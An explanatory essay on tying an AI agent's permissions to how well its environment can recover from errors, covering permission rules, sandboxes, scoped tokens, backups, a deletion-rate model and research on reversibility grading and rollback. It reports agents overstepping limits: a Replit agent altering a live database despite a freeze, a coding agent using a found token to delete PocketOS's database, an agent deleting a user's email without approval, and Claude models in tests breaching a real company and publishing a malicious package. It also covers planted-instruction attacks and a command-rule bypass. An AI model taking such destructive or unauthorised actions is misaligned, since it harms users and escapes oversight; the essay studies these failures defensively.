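# Should an AI agent's permissions vary with how well its environment can absorb errors?

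## What an agent's limits are and what they can depend on

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages, querying databases or moving money. Most current agents are built around a large language model and start from a goal that a person gives them in ordinary language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the agent then turns the goal into a plan, picks tools by reading short descriptions of them, calls outside services, interprets the results and revises its next steps. There may therefore be many steps between the person's request and the agent's actions, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a deleted file or a payment to the wrong account.

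People who deploy agents put limits on them. Most are fixed limits, which are set in advance and stay the same whatever happens around the agent. The alternative is a condition-based limit, which software recomputes from the current state of the agent's surroundings, so that the agent may do more while backups, reserves and staff are in place and less when they are missing. This is attractive because a mistake that someone can fix in ten minutes usually does little harm. It is less clear whether anyone can measure the surroundings well enough, or whether an attacker could manipulate a limit that changes.

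### Capability, authority and autonomy

A bookkeeper's capability at a small firm includes knowing how to send a bank transfer of any size to anyone. Her authority is limited to what the owner allows, which is paying suppliers on an approved list, up to a certain amount. Her autonomy depends on whether the owner checks each payment before it goes out or only reads the bank statement at the end of the month. Capability, authority and autonomy can each change alone. If she takes a course in foreign payments, her capability grows but her authority stays the same. If the owner removes a supplier from the list, her authority shrinks, though she still knows how to pay that supplier. If the owner goes on holiday and tells her to stop showing him the payments, she gains autonomy but may still pay only the same suppliers.

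An agent's capability is what it is able to do, its authority is what it is currently permitted to do, and its autonomy is how far it may act within that authority without a person approving each step. The most common mistake is to assume that an agent may do whatever it can do. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that the ability to administer medication does not authorise a machine to do so in a clinic. Autonomy is easier to confuse with capability, because people tend to supervise weak systems and leave strong ones alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, treats autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run unsupervised in the background all day, while a far more capable one might consult its user before it acts.

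Authority is hard to define because what a person means to allow often differs from what the system permits. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, count as authority only the effects that the surrounding system will permit. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that an agent may be able to take an action and have valid access to do so even after the conditions that justified the access have lapsed. In July 2025, for example, an agent on the programming platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database although its user had repeatedly ordered a freeze, according to UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*. Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared. The freeze was in the agent's instructions, but the agent's credentials still let it change the database.

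### The usual forms of limit

The simplest limit is a list of allowed tools. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has rules that allow an action, forbid it or make the agent ask for approval. The program checks the prohibitions first, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban, and it enforces the rules regardless of what the model concludes about them. Other systems bundle such rules into modes. In *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents inside other applications, read-only mode lets an agent search but not change anything, workspace-write mode allows controlled edits within a project, and a planning mode lets the agent inspect and deliberate without side effects.

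Lists of this kind let some forbidden actions through. A rule in Claude Code that forbids commands beginning with "git push", which send code to a shared repository, does not catch the same operation typed with an option between "git" and "push". This is the reason for the sandbox, an isolated space where the agent's commands can reach only certain files and network addresses. In Anthropic's design, the permission mode determines whether the agent must ask before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can touch once it runs. Anthropic reserves the mode that skips nearly all questions for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage.

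Caps limit quantity, such as the size of one payment, the total for a day, or the number of calls in a minute. A cap can be adjusted by degrees, for example by halving a spending limit, whereas permission to use a tool such as email is hard to grant in part. Condition-based schemes rely on caps for this reason. Shajari's main illustration is a trading agent whose position limits, the largest holdings it may take on, shrink when markets become disorderly.

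With an approval step, an agent's proposed action takes effect only after a reviewer approves it. The reviewer can be a person or another model. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves most edits and commands. In its auto mode, now the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, a second model reviews them instead. How much protection an approval gives depends on exactly what the reviewer approved. If the reviewer approves "Fix the grades and notify everyone," the agent still has to find the names, marks and recipients as it goes. The UT Austin lecture proposes that the agent prepare the exact change first. The approval then covers only that change, expires after fifteen minutes, and becomes void if any score or recipient changes before then.

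The last common form of limit is a short-lived credential with a narrow scope. A program usually identifies itself with a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and anyone who holds the token gets its access. In April 2026 an AI coding agent working for the startup PocketOS found a token on its user's machine and used it to delete a live database at the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token was long-lived and reached everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or one environment within it, but its setup screens did not make the choice obvious.

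A well-made grant of authority combines several of these forms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that each grant name the resource, the permitted operation, bounds on the values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and what approval it needs. Any of these entries could be fixed or could depend on something else, and the remaining question is what they should depend on.

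### The action, the agent and the environment

Suppose a company uses an agent to delete obsolete customer records. The agent reads each record and issues a delete command if it judges that the company no longer needs the record. It is sometimes wrong, because a customer who pays once a year looks much like one who has left. The company backs up its database every night, but the backup sometimes fails. It also has staff who can notice a complaint, work out what happened and restore the record, but they aren't available at all hours and their number varies.

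The company could base the agent's limits on the action. Deleting a scratch copy that the agent made an hour ago is harmless, but using the same command on the live customer table is serious. The agent and the backups are the same in both cases.

The limits could also depend on the agent itself. If a reviewer discovers that the agent has been misreading annual payers for a month, or the company replaces the agent's model with one that nobody there has tried, there is reason to trust the next deletion less, even though the command and the backups haven't changed.

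Finally, the limits could depend on the environment. For example, an agent that worked well yesterday might run the same command on the same table today, but last night's backup failed and the only person who knows how to restore a record is away until Monday. The agent is no more likely to pick the wrong customer than before, but if it does, that customer's history may be lost permanently.

In computer security, a guide for US federal agencies by Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defines a form of access control that weighs attributes of the subject making the request, the object, the requested operation and, "in some cases", environment conditions. Most current practice with agents bases permissions on the action and the agent. The UT Austin lecture, for example, sorts effects into tiers: reading a file needs no approval, sending emails and publishing grades need a person's exact consent,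 and destroying data needs two people or an emergency procedure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that less repairable actions should get more review beforehand. It warns against using the command to judge how repairable an action is, because reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a release that others have already downloaded.

An agent usually gains trust in steps. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own level of trust, so a sales agent may qualify leads freely but, on the same call, only draft contract terms for a person to handle. Zhang and Zhang let an agent gain authority through demonstrated performance, but only up to a ceiling that the user sets and performance cannot raise. Australia's signals-intelligence agency, ASD (2026), combines the two approaches. It advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before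 expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, and to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

An accident that involved no AI shows how much the environment can matter. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to clear a database directory on a standby server but cleared it on the main one. The command deleted about 300 gigabytes before he stopped it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that when engineers looked for the regular backup, they found an empty storage folder. The backup program had been failing because its version did not match the database's, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to make by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without that snapshot, the same command would have lost the company almost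 a day of data instead of six hours.

Railway's case is similar, but it involves an agent. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, customers who deleted a storage volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, while the same request through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and, within days, extended the 48-hour delay to the API. If an agent sent the same request today, with the same token and the same faulty reasoning, its user would have 48 hours to undo the deletion.

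Condition-based limits overlap with careful risk grading, which already takes the environment into account because whether a deletion is reversible depends on backups. But a grade behaves like a condition-based limit only when something checks the environment at the time of the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. It is explicit that a grade holds only for a declared environment, and that whoever deploys the agent must supply the backup. Such a declaration is an assumption, and the grade doesn't change when the assumption fails. GitLab's staff, for example, would have declared in good faith that they had backups. The paper does include one check at the time of the action, since an action counts as restorable from a saved copy only if the system confirms, before the call, that the copy exists. Claude Code does something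 similar on a small scale. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the program checks whether there is any and passes the result to the model that reviews the command.

Earned trust is less closely related to how well the environment can absorb errors. A good record is evidence of how often an agent errs, but it has no bearing on how much harm the next error will do. The record may even make the agent look more reliable than it is, if the backups were working at the time and nobody counted the mistakes that staff quietly fixed. Trust also builds over weeks of observed work, whereas the environment can change within a day. A backup can fail overnight without anyone having touched the agent, and a company can make errors easier to handle by noon by calling in another administrator.

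The environment can also affect an agent's limits by making errors more likely, or at least harder to rule out. Shajari's trading agent loses authority in a disorderly market because its evaluators tested it in calmer conditions, so their evidence about its competence no longer applies. A failed backup doesn't change the likelihood of error, but it removes the means of recovery. Both are reasons to tighten a limit, though a company would need different measurements to detect them. The question here is about recovery, and whether an agent's authority should rise and fall with the amount of error its environment can recover from. The morning after the failed copy, the company with the obsolete records could reduce the number of deletions it allows, make the agent ask before each one, or stop the agent altogether. It would also have to decide who or what may lift the restriction once there is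 a new copy.

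## What it means for an environment to absorb an error

A company that can absorb a small error may not be able to absorb a larger one of the same kind. Suppose an agent that clears out obsolete customer records mistakenly deletes the records of three live customers. Someone restores them from the previous night's backup, and the customers never find out. If the agent deletes three thousand live records among thirty thousand obsolete ones, the backup may still hold them all, but staff must first work out which deletions were wrong, while customers call about accounts that no longer exist.

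An environment's absorptive capacity at a given moment is the amount of error it can take and still be restored to an acceptable state in acceptable time. Capacity is measured separately for each kind of error, in units such as wrongly deleted records or dollars sent to the wrong account. For example, a company can have ample capacity for wrong deletions but none for leaked medical files.

Ecologists treat the amount and the time as separate properties. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) uses "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, with a faster return meaning more stability, and "resilience" for its ability to absorb change and persist. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) measures this kind of resilience by the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it starts to work differently.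 A system can have much of one property and little of the other. Fish populations in the Great Lakes were fairly steady from year to year, but after a long period of heavy fishing the sturgeon, herring and whitefish suddenly collapsed, and they did not recover when the fishing eased. The company needs both properties, because a backup is little help if it loads in ten minutes but covers a tenth of the customers, or if it covers all of them but takes a month to load.

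Holling also describes how the capacity to absorb shocks can shrink while everything appears to go well. Wild herds used to graze the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa in bursts, which kept a balance between productive grasses and deep-rooted ones that survive drought. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The land became more productive, but the deep-rooted grasses declined, and a drought that the old mixture would have survived could turn the pasture into scrub. GitLab's site likewise ran normally while its backup program was failing.

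Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how organisations such as hospitals cope with surprises, care about how much capacity a system has left. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system saturated when current events have used up its capacity to respond to new ones. If both of the company's administrators are still repairing yesterday's mistakes, a full set of backups gives it little capacity to handle today's. Woods adds that people tend to be overconfident about where the point of saturation lies. Absorptive capacity is a narrower idea than resilience as Woods uses the word in *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*. He reserves it for disruptions that the system's design did not anticipate, whereas a backup prepares for a loss that somebody foresaw.

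Organisations have to decide how much disruption is acceptable, and people who plan for computer failures have standard terms for these limits. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the maximum tolerable downtime as the total time an owner is willing to have a process out of action. The recovery time objective is the longest that one resource, such as a database, may stay unavailable before the effect on everything else becomes unacceptable. It normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff also need time to reprocess the work that piled up. The recovery point objective is the point before the failure to which the organisation can recover its data. A company that copies its records nightly and can accept re-entering a day's changes has a recovery point objective of 24 hours. A constantly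 updated mirror restores a system sooner than a tape backup but is much more expensive, so each organisation has to weigh faster recovery against the price.

### The parts of absorptive capacity

An environment's capacity to absorb an error depends on five things: how large its buffer is, how long the error takes to detect, how long the damage takes to repair, who can repair it, and whether outsiders have already seen or acted on the error.

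The buffer is the reserve that absorbs the effect of an error before it causes harm. In the company's case, it is the backup and the hours staff can spend restoring records. A copy alone may not be enough. *Data Integrity*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, uses the word "backup" only for a copy that an application can load back in. An archive, which a firm might keep for seven years to satisfy auditors, can take a week to retrieve.

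The longer errors go undetected, the less capacity an environment has to absorb them, because more errors accumulate and the good copies expire. The hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* documentation. A customer who schedules only daily backups and discovers a wrong deletion after a week will have no copy from before it. When Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries, the hardest were those in which low-grade corruption or deletion had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. People quickly notice a fault that deletes nearly a million rows in a minute, but one that deletes ten rows a minute could go unnoticed for three weeks and remove about 300,000. Engineers would then have to merge old copies with every legitimate change made since.

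Repair time is the time between discovering an error and restoring an acceptable state. Google's chapter describes an email provider whose users lost their mail for more than a week. The provider announced that the mail was gone for good, then said several days later that it could recover it. No data was lost, but by then some users had switched to other providers. Google uses 24 hours as a first estimate of "too long" for its own office applications.

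The person who made the error may not be able to repair it. Waghmare and Sufi, who grade agents' tools by reversibility, count an action as exactly restorable only if whoever takes it can also write the earlier state back without another person's help. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, similarly separate permission to carry out an action from permission to reconcile its effects afterwards. Railway's customers faced this problem in April 2026. After one customer lost a storage volume through Railway's API, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were permanent. In the PocketOS case too, Railway at first suggested that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), though it later did. PocketOS could not have recovered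 the data alone, so its capacity to absorb the deletion depended on what Railway was able and willing to do.

Waghmare and Sufi also hold that an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The company can restore a deleted customer's record exactly, but if an automatic email has told her that her account is closed, she may already have signed up with a competitor.

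### Severity, reversibility and redundancy

An environment's capacity to absorb an error is different from the error's severity, which is how much harm that error would do if nobody repaired it. Deleting the live customer table is severe whether or not there is a backup, but a company with a good backup may still absorb it. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime.

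Reversibility is a property of a single action, so each of an agent's deletions could be reversible even if together they exceed what the company can absorb. If restoring one customer takes ten minutes, the company can reverse any single wrong deletion, but reversing a thousand would take one person about four working weeks.

Redundancy means keeping several live copies so that service continues when one fails. It protects against broken equipment, but a system that keeps its copies synchronized will apply a mistaken deletion to all of them. As Google puts it, "replication and redundancy are not recoverability". In 2024 Google's cloud service deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. Replication between regions did not stop the deletion, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that the fund would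 have lost everything it stored there if it had not kept a backup with a third party. Copies help with this kind of error only if no single command or fault can reach them all.

Research on agents also uses "recoverability" in another sense. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) measures how well an agent carries on after a tool call goes wrong, for example when the tool returns a malformed response. An agent that is good at this will finish more of its tasks. But this ability doesn't help when the agent deletes the wrong customer's record, because the call succeeds and the agent sees no error.

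### Three test cases

Suppose an agent publishes the password to the company's payment service in a public code repository. Deleting the file does not make the password secret again, because anyone may have copied it. The company can change the password, which makes the copies useless but does not recover anything an intruder has already taken. The environment can therefore absorb some of the error, but how much depends almost entirely on how quickly the company acts. Organisations are often very slow. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, retested ones it had confirmed as valid in 2022. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian says that teams leave them in place because they fear that a change will cause an outage. These organisations had a means of repair but did not use it, so they absorbed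 the error little better than if they had none. If the agent had instead published a customer's medical history, the environment could not have absorbed any of the error, because the company cannot change the history to make the copies useless.

Even when a payment can be refunded, Waghmare and Sufi caution that a nominal refund does not show that all the consequences are bounded. If an agent charges a customer $400 twice, the company may have both the cash and the authority to send $400 back, but the customer's rent payment may have bounced while the money was missing. Someone must also confirm that the second charge went through, because refunding a charge that never happened would be a second error. Marla and Bhatnagar study agents that resume work after an interruption without knowing whether an earlier action took effect. They ran 336 test histories and scored each against a ledger of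 the real effects, which the recovering application could not see. If the agent instead pays $400 to a stranger, the company's cash reserve can cover the loss, but the stranger would have to agree to return the money.

In the third case, the backup sits on the same disk as the live data. If the agent removes ten customers from a table, staff can load yesterday's copy, but if it deletes the whole storage volume, the copies go too. Railway lists this among the known limitations of its backups: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, complained of this arrangement, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster copies offsite, whether or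 not a customer has set up backups. But a status page could have accurately reported last night's backup as complete while PocketOS had no capacity of its own to absorb the loss of the volume.

### A simple model

A short calculation shows how some of these parts combine. Let p be the probability that a deletion is wrong, r the number of deletions an hour and d the detection delay in hours. The agent makes p·r wrong deletions an hour, and each goes unnoticed for d hours, so at any moment the expected number of undiscovered errors is p·r·d. If the company has room to restore C records, it needs p·r·d to be no larger than C, which gives a limit on the agent's speed:

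r ≤ C / (p·d)

If one deletion in a hundred is wrong, p = 0.01. With healthy backups, the company can restore 100 records. When the backups have failed, staff can rebuild only 10, using invoices and old emails. Someone notices a wrong deletion after 2 hours on weekdays, but after 8 hours at weekends, when fewer people answer the phone. On a weekday with healthy backups, the limit is therefore 100 / (0.01 × 2), or 5,000 deletions an hour. The other limits are calculated the same way.

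| | Weekday (d = 2) | Weekend (d = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy backups (C = 100) | 5,000 an hour | 1,250 an hour |
| Failed backups (C = 10) | 500 an hour | 125 an hour |

The same agent, with the same error rate, may work forty times as fast in the best conditions as in the worst. Staffing accounts for a factor of four. A company that considered only its backups would let the agent run at 5,000 an hour on a Saturday, when the company should expect 400 undiscovered errors and could restore only 100.

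### Where the model breaks down

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrong deletion does not make the next more likely, but software errors often share a cause. If the agent has misunderstood which column holds the date of the last payment, it will be wrong about every record it reads. Abdelwahab remarks that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse as it tries to fix it.

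If every action is wrong, p is 1 and each limit should fall a hundredfold, to 50, 12.5, 5 and 1.25 deletions an hour. The company does not know this, so the agent carries on at the old limit. On a weekday with healthy backups, it makes 100 wrong deletions, the most the company can restore, in 72 seconds. By the time someone notices two hours later, it has made 10,000. At the strictest limit, on a weekend with failed backups, it makes 1,000 in eight hours, when the company can restore only 10. In every cell of the table, the damage is a hundred times what the company can restore, because each limit was calculated for an agent that is right 99 times in 100.

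In practice, people would probably notice missing customers sooner if more of them disappeared at once. But even if they noticed after ten minutes, an agent at the highest limit would have made about 830 wrong deletions, which is still eight times too many. Measuring p accurately isn't enough either, because the formula ignores how errors are spread over time. An agent that errs on one record in every hundred has the same average error rate as one that is flawless for 99 days and wrong about everything on the hundredth. The formula gives both the same limit, although the company can absorb only the first agent's errors.

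Independent errors can cause trouble too, because their number varies by chance around the mean. At 5,000 deletions an hour, the expected number of undiscovered errors is exactly 100, and the chance that the true number is higher is slightly less than 50%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the company would have to lower the limit to about 3,950. With failed backups, it would have to lower the limit from 500 to about 240, a much deeper cut, because small numbers vary more in proportion to their size. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu similarly warn that their law predicts averages over many runs, not the outcome of any one run, and assumes that the pattern of disturbances does not change over time.

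The model also leaves out repair time. After someone notices that a record is missing, it still counts against the company's capacity until someone restores it. If restoring it takes another two hours on average, the weekday limits halve.

Some harms have no buffer. Restoring a record does not help the customer who needed it during the two hours it was gone, and nothing can undo the disclosure of a medical history. If C is zero, the formula gives a limit of zero, however rarely the agent errs and however quickly someone notices. A company that lets an agent handle such files anyway must have a reason other than its ability to recover from errors.

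## How well recoverability can be judged in practice

The formula for a safe deletion rate depends on how many records the company can restore and how soon someone will notice a mistake. Somebody has to supply those figures before the agent acts, or at least decide whether anyone could correct a mistake at all. Researchers have tried grading each tool in advance, searching for a way to undo each call before it runs, and building systems that roll back an agent's work afterwards. Their tests are recent and mostly small. In several well-documented cases from 2026, people who knew a good deal about AI agents were also wrong about their agents' environments.

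### Grading tools in advance

Waghmare and Sufi's five-level scale, Reversibility Classes, is the most detailed attempt to grade recoverability. They applied it to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Each grade applies only if the call does what the agent asked, so the scale doesn't cover tool malfunctions.

| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy | Tools |
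|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can return the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
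| R4, irreversible | None | Never act alone | 115 |

R1 is the exact restoration described earlier, which requires a full record, an agent that can write it back unaided, and no outsider who has seen the change. An audit log may meet only the first requirement. The grading is also conservative. Each tool is graded by the worst thing it can do, and a call gets a lower grade only if a narrow rule covers that particular call. A database query doesn't qualify for a lower grade just because it begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, since it can still trigger functions that change data. Any unrecognised tool is graded R4.

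Toolmakers already attach simpler labels to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes and found that the result differed from the registry's grade for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. No label covers compensation, so the translation never produces an R2. More seriously, 20 tools that should need approval under the registry's grades would have run without it under the labels. The registry grades ten of those 20 as irreversible, although their toolmakers mark them as read-only.

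The registry's own labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and settled on a grade for 148, mostly by approving batches of grades that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 matched the registry. Of the other 73, Sufi graded 67 as harder to undo than the registry had. The gap was widest for R1 (restorable). The sample included all 31 tools that the registry puts in that class, but Sufi put only two tools there. One coauthor working from AI suggestions can't establish which label is right, and the paper doesn't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. But it traces many of the differences to assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could reverse it. Those depend on the tool's surroundings, and two people who read the same description can make different assumptions about them.

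Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether their gate would have caught attacks in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. Some runs had malicious instructions planted in the material the agent read. Once an agent has read any data in a session, the gate grades any call that could send information outside as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. The gate would have paused all 29 of those actions for approval, while a rule requiring approval for every write would have paused 18. All 11 extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When they counted page visits as ordinary reads, the gate would have paused only 18, so the gain came from how they classified one kind of tool and owes little to the five grades.

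Finer grading also didn't reduce interruptions. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the plain rule. Backups barely helped. When the researchers simulated saving a copy of a private file before each addition to it, 15 requests for approval disappeared, 14 of them in runs with planted instructions. All 15 files could be restored exactly, so by the scheme's own standard the agent was right to proceed, but a good backup makes the gate less strict for an agent under attack as much as for any other.

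### Undoing one change can destroy another

Some of the same paper's most useful results come from small experiments in undoing a change after someone else has worked on the same material. In one, an agent edited a text file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to sort out.

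In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, the documented way to undo an agent's commit, or saved set of changes, is to move the project's history back by one step. If a contributor has added a commit in the meantime, this removes the contributor's commit and leaves the agent's in place. In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent touched it, so comparing the two states would suggest that the recovery had succeeded.

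An action's grade can therefore get worse after the action is finished. The company with the obsolete customer records could restore a wrongly deleted table without loss in the first minute. A day later, after staff had entered new orders, loading the old copy would erase that day's work. The longer errors go undetected, the more of them there are and the harder each one is to reverse.

Even the same command may be reversible in one program and not in another. In the browser versions Waghmare and Sufi tested, closing a tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box was reversible in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a richer text editor were lost in all three. The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. They also made the later edits one at a time, so the results don't cover two people writing at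 once, and they didn't measure whether the scheme reduces harm in real use.

### Searching for a way back before each call

A grade fixed in advance can't reflect what has happened since. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that uses the current state of the database to look for a way to undo each change an agent proposes.

The gate works from a file in which a person has listed, for each tool, what would reverse it. The entry may name an exact inverse, an inverse that works only while some condition holds, or a compensating action with a loss attached, such as a cancellation fee. It may also mark the tool as irreversible or as having effects outside the system. Each possible way back carries a weight w between 0 and 1 for how confident the person is in it. When the agent proposes a series of calls, the gate starts with the last and works backwards, looks up a reversal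 for each, and checks any conditions against the current state. An exact inverse scores w. A conditional inverse scores w if its condition holds now and zero if it doesn't. A compensating action scores

w × (1 − loss)

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so a single irreversible step brings the score to zero. The gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent proposes two changes. The first has an exact inverse and scores 0.95. The second can be compensated for by a cancellation, with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.72 and the gate blocks both changes.

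Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models as agents. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models on the airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, most models did worse, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, the gate most often blocked the call to return delivered goods, which has effects outside the shop's system and therefore scores zero. Customers are usually entitled to return things, so the gate was probably blocking legitimate requests.

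Another test makes it hard to attribute the gains to the search. The researchers restricted the airline file to exact inverses, but it contained none, so the gate blocked almost every change the agent proposed. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the complete version in the same series of tests. On this evidence, a weak agent may gain as much from a gate that blocks nearly all changes as from one that searches for ways to undo them.

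Kang and colleagues call the inverse sequence their gate finds a hypothesis, because the gate never runs it. The gate has up-to-date information about the database, but it relies on the file for what each tool does. If whoever wrote the file forgot to note that a booking change also emails the passenger, the gate can find a valid inverse and approve a call that no one can fully undo.

### Rolling back after the fact

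Other researchers have built recovery systems, which give firmer evidence because a rollback either works or doesn't. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the agent's model makes a decision. The checkpoint holds the agent's working context (the conversation and results it is reasoning from) and the files in its workspace. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and return to it with a note about what went wrong.

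In one test, an agent repaired a software library, then ran a cataloguing program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately faulty files it had been told to preserve. An agent without AgentRewind made new faulty files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent with AgentRewind went back to the moment before the mistake, kept its repairs, and chose the right setting. Over 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the agent's context but not its files lowered the success rate to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding at all.

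The system can also restore only the files in the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere. It could restore a customer list that an agent had deleted from its own folder, but it couldn't reverse delete commands that the agent had sent to the company's database.

Compensation systems try to reverse such outside effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and pairs each tool with another that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a call fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the reversing tools, starting with the one for the most recent call. The pairs come from the developer or the tool's description. If neither supplies one, the system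 asks a language model to find it.

If Perera and colleagues' system finds no tool to reverse a call, it treats the call as having had no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi, by contrast, treat an unknown tool as irreversible. Perera and colleagues argue that a system that raised an error whenever it couldn't "unprint" something would interrupt a great deal of harmless work, but they acknowledge that their assumption needs more study. It is the wrong assumption for setting an agent's authority, because actions that nobody can reverse are the most likely to lack a reversing tool.

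The system also performed unevenly. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. The system succeeded in two of three runs with one model and in none of three with GPT-5.4. It also starts only when a call fails or a user-written check flags a problem, so a wrong deletion that goes through would not normally trigger it.

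In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the complete logs of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its origin. The results suggest that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the restored agent would have followed again. AgentRewind's note to the agent is meant to prevent this repetition, and success in AgentRewind's tests dropped to 51.2% without the note.

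The same study gives little reason to rely on agents to notice their own errors. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and became apparent much later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgements, and the sample consists only of failures, so the figures don't describe agents in general. Still, a company should have better evidence than this before it sets a short detection delay on the assumption that its agent will promptly report a wrong deletion.

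### Surroundings that people misjudged

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an agent had begun deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to remove and wait for her approval, and it had done this properly for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so much larger that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation to make room, and the compressed version left out her instruction. She noticed quickly, but messages from her phone didn't stop it, and she had to run to the computer.

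The weeks of good behaviour were sound evidence of how the agent would handle an inbox of that size. Yue had also assumed, as most people would, that she could halt the agent from anywhere. The delay d in the formula for a safe deletion rate should therefore run until the agent stops, which may be some time after a person notices the problem.

When PocketOS's agent deleted a volume, the backups were deleted too because of where they were stored. A check immediately before the call, of the kind that Waghmare and Sufi require, could still have found the backups in place. To be useful, the check would also have had to establish whether the proposed command could delete them.

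Anthropic was wrong about whether its Claude models could affect systems outside a test. In the company's cybersecurity exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew this until a July 2026 review of 141,006 test runs.

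In four runs of one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude broke into the real one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed the incidents.

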